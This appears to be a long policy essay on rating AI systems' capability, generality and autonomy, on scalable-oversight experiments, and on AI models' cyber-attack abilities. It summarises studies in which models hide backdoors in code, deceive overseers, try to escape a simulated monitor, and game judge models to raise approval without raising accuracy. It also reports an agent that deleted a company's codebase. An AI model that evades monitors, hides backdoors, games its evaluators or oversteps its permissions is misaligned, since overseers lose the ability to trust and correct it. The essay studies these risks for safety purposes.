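*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) sets out the best-known rival scheme. It rates systems by performance, meaning how well they do a task compared with people, and by generality, meaning the range of tasks on which they reach a given performance. "Emerging" systems match or slightly exceed an unskilled person. "Competent" systems reach at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" systems the 90th and "virtuoso" systems the 99th, while "superhuman" systems outperform everyone.

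A system's rating depends heavily on whom it is compared with. Morris and colleagues would compare a system's written English only with that of adults who are fluent and literate in English. To be a "competent AGI", a system must reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, although it may do much better on some. In September 2023, they considered leading chatbots competent at short essays and simple code but only "emerging" overall.

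Performance is close to Bengio's raw intellectual power, but Morris and colleagues deliberately leave scope of action out of these levels. One of the paper's principles is to focus on potential and ignore deployment, because legal or social obstacles can keep a capable system out of use. They put autonomy on a separate scale that runs from AI as a tool, through consultant, collaborator and expert, to a fully autonomous agent. They argue that greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible but doesn't oblige anyone to use them.

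The separate autonomy scale describes how a person and a system divide the work, which has little to do with how much the work affects. A program that sorts holiday photos and one that runs a power grid would have the same level of autonomy if both were fully autonomous, though an error by the second could leave a city without electricity.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of rival AGI definitions, credits Morris and colleagues with defining the role of autonomy precisely. It also finds that the percentiles need further specification and that there is no set procedure for changing the levels or choosing benchmarks. Since Morris and colleagues work for a company that builds these systems, a regulator would want someone else to decide when a model moves up a level.

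*Mind the Gap* (2026) makes a more basic objection, that autonomy is not a matter of degree at all. It argues that agents have a different architecture from other AI systems, and criticises the EU AI Act, US guidance and an earlier Singapore framework for placing autonomy on a continuous scale. The objection is partly right, because a chat model becomes a different kind of system once scaffolding carries out its requests. But a deployer can still choose how many of the resulting agent's actions need approval, and it would be strange not to call those differences in approval degrees of autonomy.

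### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four properties

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) comes closest to rating scope of action. It scores agents from 0 to 5 on autonomy, generality, goal complexity (how well an agent can break a goal into parts and balance them) and efficacy (how well it can perceive and change an environment).

An agent's efficacy score depends on its impact within its environment and on the type of environment. Impact may be constrained, intermediate or comprehensive. The environment may be simulated, "mediated" (the agent affects the world only through people) or physical. Constrained impact in a simulated environment scores 1, and each step up on either scale adds a point, so comprehensive impact in a physical environment scores 5. An agent that can only observe scores 0 in any environment.

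Kasirzadeh and Gabriel illustrate the scheme with four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These profiles can distinguish systems that Aguirre's tiers group together. In his scheme, a lawn mower and a trading bot with authority over billions of dollars could both be RT-1, strong in autonomy alone, but their profiles could differ in efficacy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also stress that one model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and environment, as in the earlier example of a firm that uses the same model as a chat assistant and a payment agent.

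The payment agent does not fit neatly into the efficacy scale, though. Its environment is not simulated, because the agent transfers real money, and not mediated, because no person carries out the transfer. Nor is it physical as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define the term, because the agent does not handle tangible objects. They have the same difficulty classifying Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which acts mainly through people but can also operate other software directly. The scale has no clear place for bank transfers and computer intrusions, which are the routes in Bengio's thought experiment.

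Efficacy also leaves out society's defences. An agent attacking a hospital's computers would score the same whether or not the hospital had patched them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call efficacy a loose proxy for causal power and suggest that adding speed, scale and reversibility could improve it. Scale seems especially important, because a chatbot that slightly influences each of several hundred million people may matter more than a robot that completely controls one warehouse.

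They mention one possible numerical measure, "empowerment", which is how much an agent's actions can influence what it later senses. They suggest that, on a scale from 0 to 1, values below about a third correspond to constrained impact and values above two-thirds to comprehensive impact. Empowerment would be useful for comparing agents in the same environment, but it does not distinguish important from trivial influence, so an agent with complete control of a video game could outscore one with partial control of a dam.

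Raw intellectual power is harder to find in this scheme. AlphaGo defeated the best human Go players, but its profile doesn't reflect this, since it has one goal and one skill. Goal complexity is the nearest equivalent, and it also has the clearest effect on oversight. People can check a document summary against one they wrote themselves, but a plan that balances many objectives over several months may be too difficult for them to judge.

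Aguirre's ratings don't include scope of action, though his test for autonomy partly covers it by referring to actions that matter in the real world. He does mention it in his account of "Tool AI", the controllable systems he wants companies to build instead of AGI, where he writes that autonomous systems need guarantees that limit their scope of action. A guarantee, as he uses the term, is a numerical probability of failure with a good reason to believe it, as engineers provide for other safety-critical machines. A regulator could add such a requirement to any of the three schemes.

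### How people measure the properties now

None of these schemes includes an agreed set of tests. Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed the available metrics in *Defining AI Agents* and found no standard set for measuring the characteristics of agents. Researchers instead use separate measures, three of which roughly correspond to general capability, breadth and how long a system works independently.

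The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 0.1, a model ten points above the difficulty should score about 73%, and one ten points below should score about 27%. Epoch fits all the values together, so it can compare models that took different tests. The scale's zero point and the size of a point are arbitrary. Epoch rates GPT-4 at 125.8 and GPT-5 at 150 in its tables, and GPT-6 Astra at 167 on its September 2026 page about that model.

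The index is a single number, so it does not show how a model's ability varies between tasks. Two models with the same index could have different strengths, and a model might be excellent at mathematics but poor at noticing that an invoice is forged. The index also omits a model's tools, permissions and propensities. It is a reasonable measure of raw intellectual power, at least for the kinds of problem found in benchmarks, but it provides almost no information about scope of action.

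*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) measures breadth more directly. It defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides cognition into ten areas based on a psychological theory of human intelligence. The areas include general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, memory, and visual and auditory processing, each worth up to 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories, a weakness that would be easy to miss in an overall average.

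A deployed system can sometimes make up for gaps in its model. An agent that saves notes to a file, for example, can compensate for some of its model's poor memory, so the model's score may understate what the agent can do. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which extends the work of Morris and colleagues, argues that existing efforts do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. It proposes a new taxonomy of cognitive abilities to address this.

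METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, measures a model's "time horizon". It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly involving software, and then gives the same tasks to the model. It fits a curve to the results, in which the model's chance of success falls as the human time increases. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the model's chance of success on this curve is 50%. A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person four hours, though the model may finish them in minutes.

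METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) lists horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the test has too few long tasks. Horizons are now long enough to worry about, but the test no longer measures the longest ones well.

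Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use task length as a proxy for goal complexity, while people often cite METR's figures as evidence of autonomy. Both uses are defensible, because long tasks usually require a system to plan and keep working without help. But METR's tasks have clear success criteria and low stakes, so they don't test how an agent behaves when its instructions are vague, when someone is trying to deceive it, or when a mistake is irreversible.

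### Can anyone limit the properties separately?

Aguirre's policy depends on keeping at least one of the three properties low while the others rise. This clearly works for narrow systems. AlphaFold, for example, got better at predicting protein structures without becoming more general. Aguirre notes that many of the most capable systems for images, speech, games and scientific prediction are narrow and fall well within his compute limits.

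General-purpose models are less cooperative. All three measures above rose together between GPT-4 and GPT-5:

| Measure | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 125.8 | 150 |
| *A Definition of AGI* score | 27% | 57% |
| METR 50% time horizon | 3.5 minutes | 214 minutes |

Two models are weak evidence, but larger comparisons show the same pattern. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed the benchmark scores of many public language models and found that a single dimension accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. A model that does well on one benchmark therefore usually does well on the others. Epoch's index relies on this pattern, since one number could not otherwise predict scores on dozens of tests.

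The abilities may be separable despite the correlation. Developers tend to increase a model's size, data and training on every kind of task at once, so scores would rise together even if developers could improve each ability separately. Aguirre expects abilities to be imperfectly correlated in AI, perhaps in different ways than in people. Cases where developers deliberately hold one ability down are more informative.

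O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* by removing text about dangerous biology from a model's training data. The model was more than ten times better at resisting later attempts to teach it the material than models given safeguards after training, and its unrelated abilities did not get noticeably worse. This is good evidence that developers can make a model less general in one chosen area. But the model could still use the missing information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool.

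Developers can also try to delete knowledge after training, a technique called machine unlearning. The Singapore Consensus describes it as effective when nobody interferes with the model, but reports that even the more tamper-resistant methods withstand only a few hundred steps of hostile retraining. That may be adequate for a model on a company's own servers, but it is weak protection for one that anybody can download.

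Limiting intelligence is simple in principle, because a deployer can choose a less capable model. Many everyday tasks, such as summarising a document, do not need the best model available. Because the three abilities are correlated, a less intelligent model will usually also be less general and less able to work alone, which is an advantage here. But the deployer loses all three kinds of usefulness and will be strongly tempted to upgrade.

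Autonomy seems the easiest property to limit, since a deployer can withhold tools or require approval without changing the model. But improvements in one property affect the others. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect better reasoning to raise both autonomy and goal complexity, because an agent that can get past obstacles needs less human guidance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools scores a point higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, and the same on generality.

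A regulator should therefore trust a claim of "low generality" more for a system that never had broad training than for a general model with parts removed. It should also check claims of low autonomy regularly, because a system's permissions can change in an afternoon.

### Autonomy granted and autonomy reliably exercised

These schemes use "autonomy" in two senses. Morris and colleagues' scale mostly describes the autonomy people grant a system, while METR measures how much work a model can complete independently. Aguirre's test mixes the two. He doesn't consider GPT-4 strongly autonomous, even though enthusiasts connected it to a scaffold called AutoGPT in 2023 and let it run by itself. This is probably because GPT-4 could not accomplish much on its own.

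Accidents become more likely when people grant a model more autonomy than it can exercise reliably. The Singapore Consensus cites an agent that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025, and describes a persistent gap between the abilities benchmarks suggest and the real tasks agents perform reliably. If a model can exercise more autonomy than anyone has granted it, the immediate danger is lower, but a change of permissions could quickly turn it into a much more powerful agent. Measuring a model's METR time horizon can reveal that potential before a deployment does.

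A long time horizon is still a poor guide to how much autonomy a firm should grant, because a 50% success rate is far too low for most work. Suppose a model has a 16-hour horizon, and its odds of success fall by a factor of 1.8 each time the length of the task doubles. (The factor is invented, but not unusual for this kind of curve.) Then the model succeeds:

- 50% of the time on 16-hour tasks
- 80% of the time on tasks of a little over three hours
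- 99% of the time on tasks of about five minutes

The last figure comes from extending the curve a long way, so it is only a rough illustration. But a firm that needs 99% reliability should probably rely on this model only for tasks of up to five minutes. Someone who wants to attack the firm may accept the model's lower reliability on 16-hour tasks, since an attacker can often try again after a failure. A model can therefore be dangerous even when it is too unreliable for its owner to use.

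A reliability rating also needs to account for the consequences of an agent's failures. Lassiter and Bent describe a "tool dexterity index" that gives an agent 1 point for using the best tool, subtracts 1 for misusing a tool and subtracts half a point for ignoring a better one, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. Over ten opportunities, an agent that used the best tool seven times, misused a tool twice and ignored a better one once would score 0.45, whether the misuses involved a calculator or the company's bank account.

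## An experiment on weaker models overseeing stronger ones

How well an overseer can supervise an AI system depends on the abilities of both. An expert may be able to check code that baffles a trainee, so a regulator cannot judge from the system's capability rating alone whether anyone will be able to supervise it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how the success of oversight changes as the gap in ability between overseer and system grows. They had language models of different abilities play games in which one side tries to deceive or escape and the other tries to stop it. From the results, they estimated that an overseer would succeed against a much more capable opponent less than 15% of the time in three of the four games, and slightly more than half the time in the fourth.

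### Earlier experiments

"Scalable oversight" refers to methods that could let a less capable overseer supervise a more capable system. One is debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two models argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge. Each has an incentive to point out flaws in the other's case, so the judge does not have to find them alone.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Both human and language model judges were more accurate with debate.

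Another method, weak-to-strong training, uses a small model's answers to train a larger one. Burns and colleagues found that the larger model can be more accurate than the small one after this training. They proposed that the larger model already has the relevant knowledge and the training brings it out.

These results were encouraging, but the debate experiments compared only a few models, so they could not show how quickly oversight gets worse as the gap between the weaker and stronger models widens.

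### Measuring the gap with Elo ratings

Engels and colleagues express the gap in Elo ratings, a system that Arpad Elo developed for chess. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. For an overseer and its opponent, the formula is

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400)),

where the gap is the opponent's rating minus the overseer's.

| Gap | Overseer's chance of winning |
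|---|---|
| −400 (overseer ahead) | 90.9% |
| −200 | 76.0% |
| 0 | 50.0% |
| 200 | 24.0% |
| 400 | 9.1% |
| 800 | 1.0% |

At a gap of 400, the opponent wins ten games for every one that the overseer wins. At 800, it wins a hundred.

Each model in the study has a general rating and, for each game, one rating for how well it plays as the overseer and another for how well it plays as the opponent. The general rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. The game ratings come from the results of those games.

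The formula uses game ratings, but the study's main results are for a gap of 400 points in general ratings. A model could be 400 points ahead in general rating but only 50 points ahead at a particular game, and the overseer would then still win that game about 43% of the time.

The study used fourteen models, ranging from Llama 3.2 3B (general rating 1103) to a version of GPT-4o (1377). These ratings imply that voters would prefer GPT-4o's answer to Llama's about 83% of the time.

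### How general ability becomes skill at a game

Below some level of general ability, a player cannot play a game at all, so a small improvement makes no difference. A toddler who becomes slightly cleverer will still lose every game of chess. Above that level, skill rises with ability until the player is as good as the game allows. Two perfect tic-tac-toe players always draw, and making one of them smarter changes nothing. Engels and colleagues approximate this pattern with three straight lines:

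- skill = s₁, if g ≤ g₁
- skill = s₁ + α(g − g₁), if g is between g₁ and g₂
- skill = s₂, if g ≥ g₂

Here g is the general rating, g₁ is the level at which a model can start to play, and g₂ is the level at which it stops improving. The slope α is how many points of game skill a model gains for each point of general ability.

The first test of this used a simple counting game. Players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 can always win, because the other player can then only bring the total to between 17 and 20. The models wrote programs to play the game, and their results roughly followed the expected pattern. Performance did not improve with general ability among the weakest models, improved among stronger ones, and levelled off once models found the perfect strategy. Some of the weaker models did not fit this pattern,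 possibly because Arena votes reflect how much people like an answer as well as how intelligent it is.

The slopes determine whether AI progress makes oversight easier or harder. Suppose overseers gain one point of game skill per point of general ability, and opponents gain half a point. If both improve by 100 points in general ability, the overseer gains 50 points of game skill relative to the opponent. If the slopes are reversed, the overseer loses 50. The model doesn't guarantee that smarter systems are harder to oversee, so the researchers had to measure the slopes for each game.

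### The four games

In the party game Mafia, one player is secretly the Mafia and removes another player each night. Each day, everyone discusses who the Mafia might be and votes someone out. The five villagers are the overseers. Both sides played better as their general ability rose, but the villagers improved faster, so extra ability helped more with detecting lies than with telling them.

In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers over three rounds, and a judge decides who is right. The judge is the overseer and the debaters are the opponents. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while debaters' ratings hardly changed with capability, which is unsurprising because one debater's win is the other's loss. Two other sets of questions gave similar results, but on a fourth, neither judges' nor debaters' skill at Debate changed much with capability.

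Backdoor Code is closest to the coding agent from the background section. One model hides harmful behaviour in a working program, and another reviews the program and decides whether something is wrong. The hidden behaviour counts only if the program still passes its original tests. Skill at hiding the behaviour rose steeply with general ability, while skill at reviewing barely rose.

This was the most worrying of the four patterns, but the details are less alarming. More capable models succeeded more often because they were better at keeping the program working. Among working programs, reviewers caught the problem about as often whether the model was strong or weak, so the stronger models were no better at hiding it.

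In Wargames, one model plays an AI system trying to escape from a fictional company, and another plays the company's monitor. Each sends a list of actions to a third model, the narrator, which turns them into a story. After five simulated months, the narrator decides whether the AI escaped. Models with greater general ability did better as the monitor but not as the AI trying to escape.

The last column of the table gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds across a 400-point gap in general ability.

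| Game | Effect of general ability on overseers | Effect on opponents | Success at 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Strong improvement | Some improvement | 13.5% |
| Debate | Improvement | Almost none | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Slight improvement | Strong improvement | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Improvement | Almost none | 9.4% |

A judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time, so Debate's 51.7% means that the judge has learned almost nothing from the debate. In the other games, a player who acts at random almost never wins, so their much lower figures can't be compared directly with Debate's.

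Wargames has the lowest figure even though greater ability helped only the overseers. This is probably because the escaping system starts with a large advantage, which a better overseer reduces but does not eliminate. Engels and colleagues therefore recommend looking for forms of oversight that favour the overseer when the two sides are equally capable, and in which extra ability helps the overseer more than the system being overseen.

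### Nested oversight

In nested oversight, people start with a weak model they trust and use it to oversee a slightly stronger one. If that works, they trust the stronger model and use it to oversee the next, and so on. Adding steps narrows the gap between each overseer and the model it oversees, but every step has to succeed. The success rates in the table above assume the best number of steps for each game.

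Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers. Suppose that skill at the game rises point for point with general ability on both sides, and that an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, because the game is easier for the overseer. The people in charge need to cover a 400-point gap in general ability. If they use n equal steps, the chance that all of them succeed is

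P = [1 / (1 + 10^((400/n − 400)/400))]^n.

With one step, the opponent's greater ability cancels the overseer's advantage, so the overseer has a 50% chance of winning. With two steps, each opponent is only 200 points more capable than its overseer, so the overseer keeps a 200-point advantage at the game and wins 76% of the time. Both steps succeed with probability 0.76 × 0.76, or about 57.7%.

| Steps | Success with a 400-point advantage | Success with no advantage |
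|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 57.7% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 55.7% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 52.0% | 1.7% |

With a third step, each step is safer, at 82%, but there is one more chance to fail, and the overall result is slightly worse than with two steps.

The last column uses the same calculation for a game that favours neither side, and here extra steps only do harm. However small the step, the overseer is a little less capable than its opponent and wins less than half the time, so a longer chain multiplies together more probabilities below one half. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is always best in this case.

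Nested oversight can help a great deal when the overseer's advantage is large. With a 1,000-point advantage and a 1,000-point gap, one step again succeeds 50% of the time, but six steps succeed about 95%. As the advantage grows without limit, the best number of steps approaches one for every 174 points of the gap.

In the fitted results for Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of steps rose with the size of the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best for intermediate gaps, but one was best for large gaps because programmers improved much faster with ability than reviewers did. In all four games, the chance of success generally fell as the gap grew, regardless of the number of steps.

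A developer that keeps building stronger models also has to repeat the process. Suppose a company releases one new generation each year, oversight of each generation has a 90% chance of succeeding, and any failure is permanent. The chance of avoiding failure for seven years is 0.9^7, or about 48%. Engels and colleagues call the time until this chance falls to one half the "control half-life". They note that no such numbers exist for AI, whereas US regulators require the yearly chance of damage to a nuclear reactor's core to be below one in 10,000.

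### How much the estimates can support

The weakest and strongest models in the experiment were only 274 points apart, so the estimates for a 400-point gap depend on extending the fitted lines to models that nobody tested. This matters especially for Backdoor Code, where even the strongest programmers did not clearly beat the weakest reviewers more than half the time. The 10% estimate therefore describes a situation much worse than anything the researchers observed. It could be right, but the lines might also flatten out, as they did in the counting game.

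Every overseer in the study was a language model, so a company can't use the results to estimate how capable a model its own staff could supervise. A human reviewer may be slower than a model but understand the company's business better, and people have no Chatbot Arena ratings to place them on the same scale.

The games also differ from real deployments. The models behaved deceptively because the researchers asked them to, so the results do not show how often a deployed system would try to deceive. Wargames is especially unrealistic, because its outcome depends on the narrator's idea of a good story. In 12% of the transcripts, the person the AI was trying to manipulate was a scientist named Dr. Anya Sharma, who seems to be a character from a chatbot website. A real monitor would have logs, access controls and perhaps a shutdown procedure, and a real agent might take thousands of actions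 a day.

Within each game, the researchers varied the players' ability but kept what they were allowed to do the same. In the terms of Bengio's testimony, the study therefore provides evidence about raw intellectual power but little evidence about scope of action. A useful follow-up would repeat Backdoor Code with opponents that could also run programs or send messages, to test whether wider permissions hurt the overseer more than greater intelligence does.

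Another weakness of the nested estimates is that they multiply success rates from single-step games, which assumes that the steps are independent. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors compound or partly cancel. For example, a mistake that the first overseer misses could affect how the next model judges its own successor.

Even so, the study gives some reason to doubt that a company can solve the problem just by assigning a cheap model to watch an expensive one. The finding that success depends on the kind of oversight is much more reliable than the exact percentages.

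### Overseers with the same blind spots

An overseer can also fail because it makes the same mistakes as the system it oversees. Suppose the payment agent accepts 10% of forged invoices, and a second model that reviews its payments also misses 10% of forgeries. If their errors are independent, only 1% of forgeries get past both. If both models miss the same forgeries, the full 10% get through and the second model adds no protection.

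Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a way to measure this overlap. Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so a fair measure has to subtract the agreement expected by chance. The simplest version is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. If they are instead both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A score of zero means the errors overlap no more than chance would predict. Goel and colleagues refine the measure by treating two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by accounting for each model's confidence.

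They then asked nine models to judge whether other models' answers to difficult questions were correct, without showing the judges the right answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more like themselves. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged that a smaller model from its own family was right 71% of the time and that Llama-3.1-70B was right 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the smaller Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model got 51%, so the judge had ranked them in the wrong order.

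Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy, since more accurate models should earn higher scores anyway and may also resemble the judge more. The bias remained for all nine judges. It also extended to models outside the judge's family, so a company can't avoid it just by buying its overseer from another developer.

They also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even across developers. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and harder questions explained little of it. This is a problem for nested oversight because small steps keep the gap in ability narrow but may also pair each model with an overseer that makes similar mistakes. A larger step could bring in more varied judgement, but the overseer would be less capable.

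Weak-to-strong training involves a similar trade-off. In 180 training runs, the large models began with an average accuracy of 75.1%, while their small supervisors averaged 79.2% because they had already been trained on the task. After learning from the supervisors' answers, the large models reached 82.5%. They gained more on tasks where the two models had made different mistakes, presumably because the supervisor had more to teach them.

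Goel and colleagues found correlations. To establish causes, they would need to make models less similar without making them worse. They also measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, and two models that choose the same wrong option might make different mistakes when they review a long program.

Research from 2026 mostly supports the finding about shared errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. If the models' errors were independent, a majority vote among nine should be much more accurate than any one of them. Kohli measured how far the panel fell short with the formula

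effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel had only 2.18 effective votes. No number of additional judges with the same correlation could raise that above about 2.6. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, and the best single judge's was 71.8%.

Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, although nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli took the majority view of a hundred people as the correct answer and deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree. But a separate test, in which the judges chose the better of two responses, also gave about two effective votes. The equivalent figures for human judges on the sentence tasks ranged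 from about 4 to 5.8, which is a good argument for keeping some people in the process.

The same pattern appears in other kinds of work. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with a different kind of automated judge on grading tasks. The language models' errors were also correlated, and upgrading to each vendor's more capable version did not fix this.

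### Is the gap what matters?

Engels and colleagues treat oversight as a contest between two abilities, so a mediocre overseer should do fine against a poor opponent. Alternatively, the overseer's own ability may matter more. Wang (2026) tested this in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* by training two small models on school mathematics problems and rewarding them whenever a judge model approved their answers.

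The judges could not see the correct answers, and training often raised approval without improving accuracy. With a judge of 3 billion parameters, the smaller model's approval rate rose from 57% to 91%, while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. This shows that an overseer can fail even when it is more capable than the model it oversees, as this judge was.

Wang then compared this pairing with a larger model under a judge of 7 billion parameters. If the gap between judge and model were decisive, the 3-billion-parameter judge should have taken longer to fail, because it had a bigger advantage over its model. Instead, it began to fail between 2.6 and 3.5 times sooner, depending on the threshold. Across all twelve pairings, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were also fooled less by the end.

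A judge's size was a poor predictor of how well it caught wrong answers. Late in training, three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from different developers accepted 47%, 76% and 89% of the smaller model's wrong answers. A company that chose its overseer by size alone could easily pick the worst of the three.

Still, Wang concludes that twelve pairings are too few to tell the two explanations apart. Only one judge was smaller than the model it judged, and that judge solved the problems about as well as the model did. The results therefore provide little evidence about overseers that are clearly weaker than the models they oversee. An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, ran the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction, and Wang checked the results.

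In *FormalJudge* (2026), language-model judges became less accurate at detecting deception as the agents they reviewed got larger, and small judges did worse than large ones. This is some evidence that the abilities of both the judge and the agent matter. A mathematical result by Dorner and colleagues, which Kohli cites, also suggests a limit to such oversight. When a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, even the best correction for its biases can at most halve the number of answers that someone has to check independently.

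A better procedure can make up for some of an overseer's weakness. In *FormalJudge*, the overseeing model only picks out individual facts from the agent's record, and a conventional program checks whether they are logically consistent with the rules. This way, a judge with 7 billion parameters could accurately assess agents with 72 billion. The firm could use the same approach for its payment agent, since a program can easily check whether a payment matches an approved invoice. Rules for judging whether a business plan is wise would be harder to write.

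Debate may also help weak judges most. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton and colleagues weakened a judge by stopping it from reasoning step by step and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The weakened judge was easier to fool, as they expected, but it benefited more from extra rounds of debate. This result is more hopeful than Debate's 51.7% in the earlier study, though the two are hard to compare because Kenton and colleagues used debate to train the models.

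### Oversight that people cannot check

The 2026 Singapore Consensus warns that even if these methods work, developers could use them to build systems that people cannot reliably monitor. A company that had only human reviewers might stop when its models became too difficult for them to understand. If it trusts AI overseers instead, it has less reason to stop. In a nested chain of six steps, people may be able to check the first overseer directly, but they have to rely on the last overseer's assessment of the system they ultimately want to oversee.

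The Consensus lists research on scalable oversight among its priorities. If competitors are going to build such systems anyway, imperfect AI overseers are probably better than none. But that argument is weaker for a company at the frontier, because its own decision to continue helps make its competitors continue. The Consensus also points out that nobody has verified whether the overseers are aligned, and urges caution about research presented as safety work that mainly makes more capable systems possible.

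*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier company using scalable oversight protocols in production, and no research on how people could keep up with large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments from automated AI research. Yet the Singapore Consensus reports that developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems internally, including in safety evaluations. Both can be true, because a company can have one model check another's work without following a protocol that researchers have tested. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra. If companies already depend on informal AI oversight, they should at least test the overseeing models on cases where people know the right answer, and repeat the tests as the models change.

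## Cyber capability and society's defences: Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

When a developer's oversight fails, the harm depends on how well everyone else has prepared. Cybersecurity is the best case for studying this, because within a few months in 2026 AI models became much better at breaking into computers, while many organisations still took weeks to fix a known flaw. The two models that stand out are Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI classed as a critical cyber risk in September. Both companies restricted access to their model's strongest cyber abilities, partly to give defenders time.

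### Mythos Preview and a simulated attack on a company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

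In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, a gap at least this large in favour of the newer version would appear about 18% of the time even if the two versions were equally good. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts, so the improvement is probably real. Both versions had the same name, so anyone relying on the April results would have underestimated the model a month later.

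The simulations are easier than many real networks. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending the network, there are few defensive tools, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

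The absence of defenders affects how to interpret the "3 in 10" figure. An attacker who can make five unnoticed attempts, each with a 30% chance of success, has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. At a company with a good security team, the first failed attempt might alert the staff, who could then shut the attacker out.

AISI also estimates a time horizon for cyber tasks, similar to METR's for software but at an 80% success rate. In November 2025, it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. These numbers are uncertain because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more. AISI also limits how much text a model can process on each task, because without that limit the newest models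 succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon.

### How OpenAI defines High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out when the company must add safeguards to a model. It covers severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

A model has High cyber capability if it removes the bottlenecks that currently limit how many attacks people can carry out. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. A model has Critical capability if it meets either of these conditions:

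- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working attacks from them, without human intervention.
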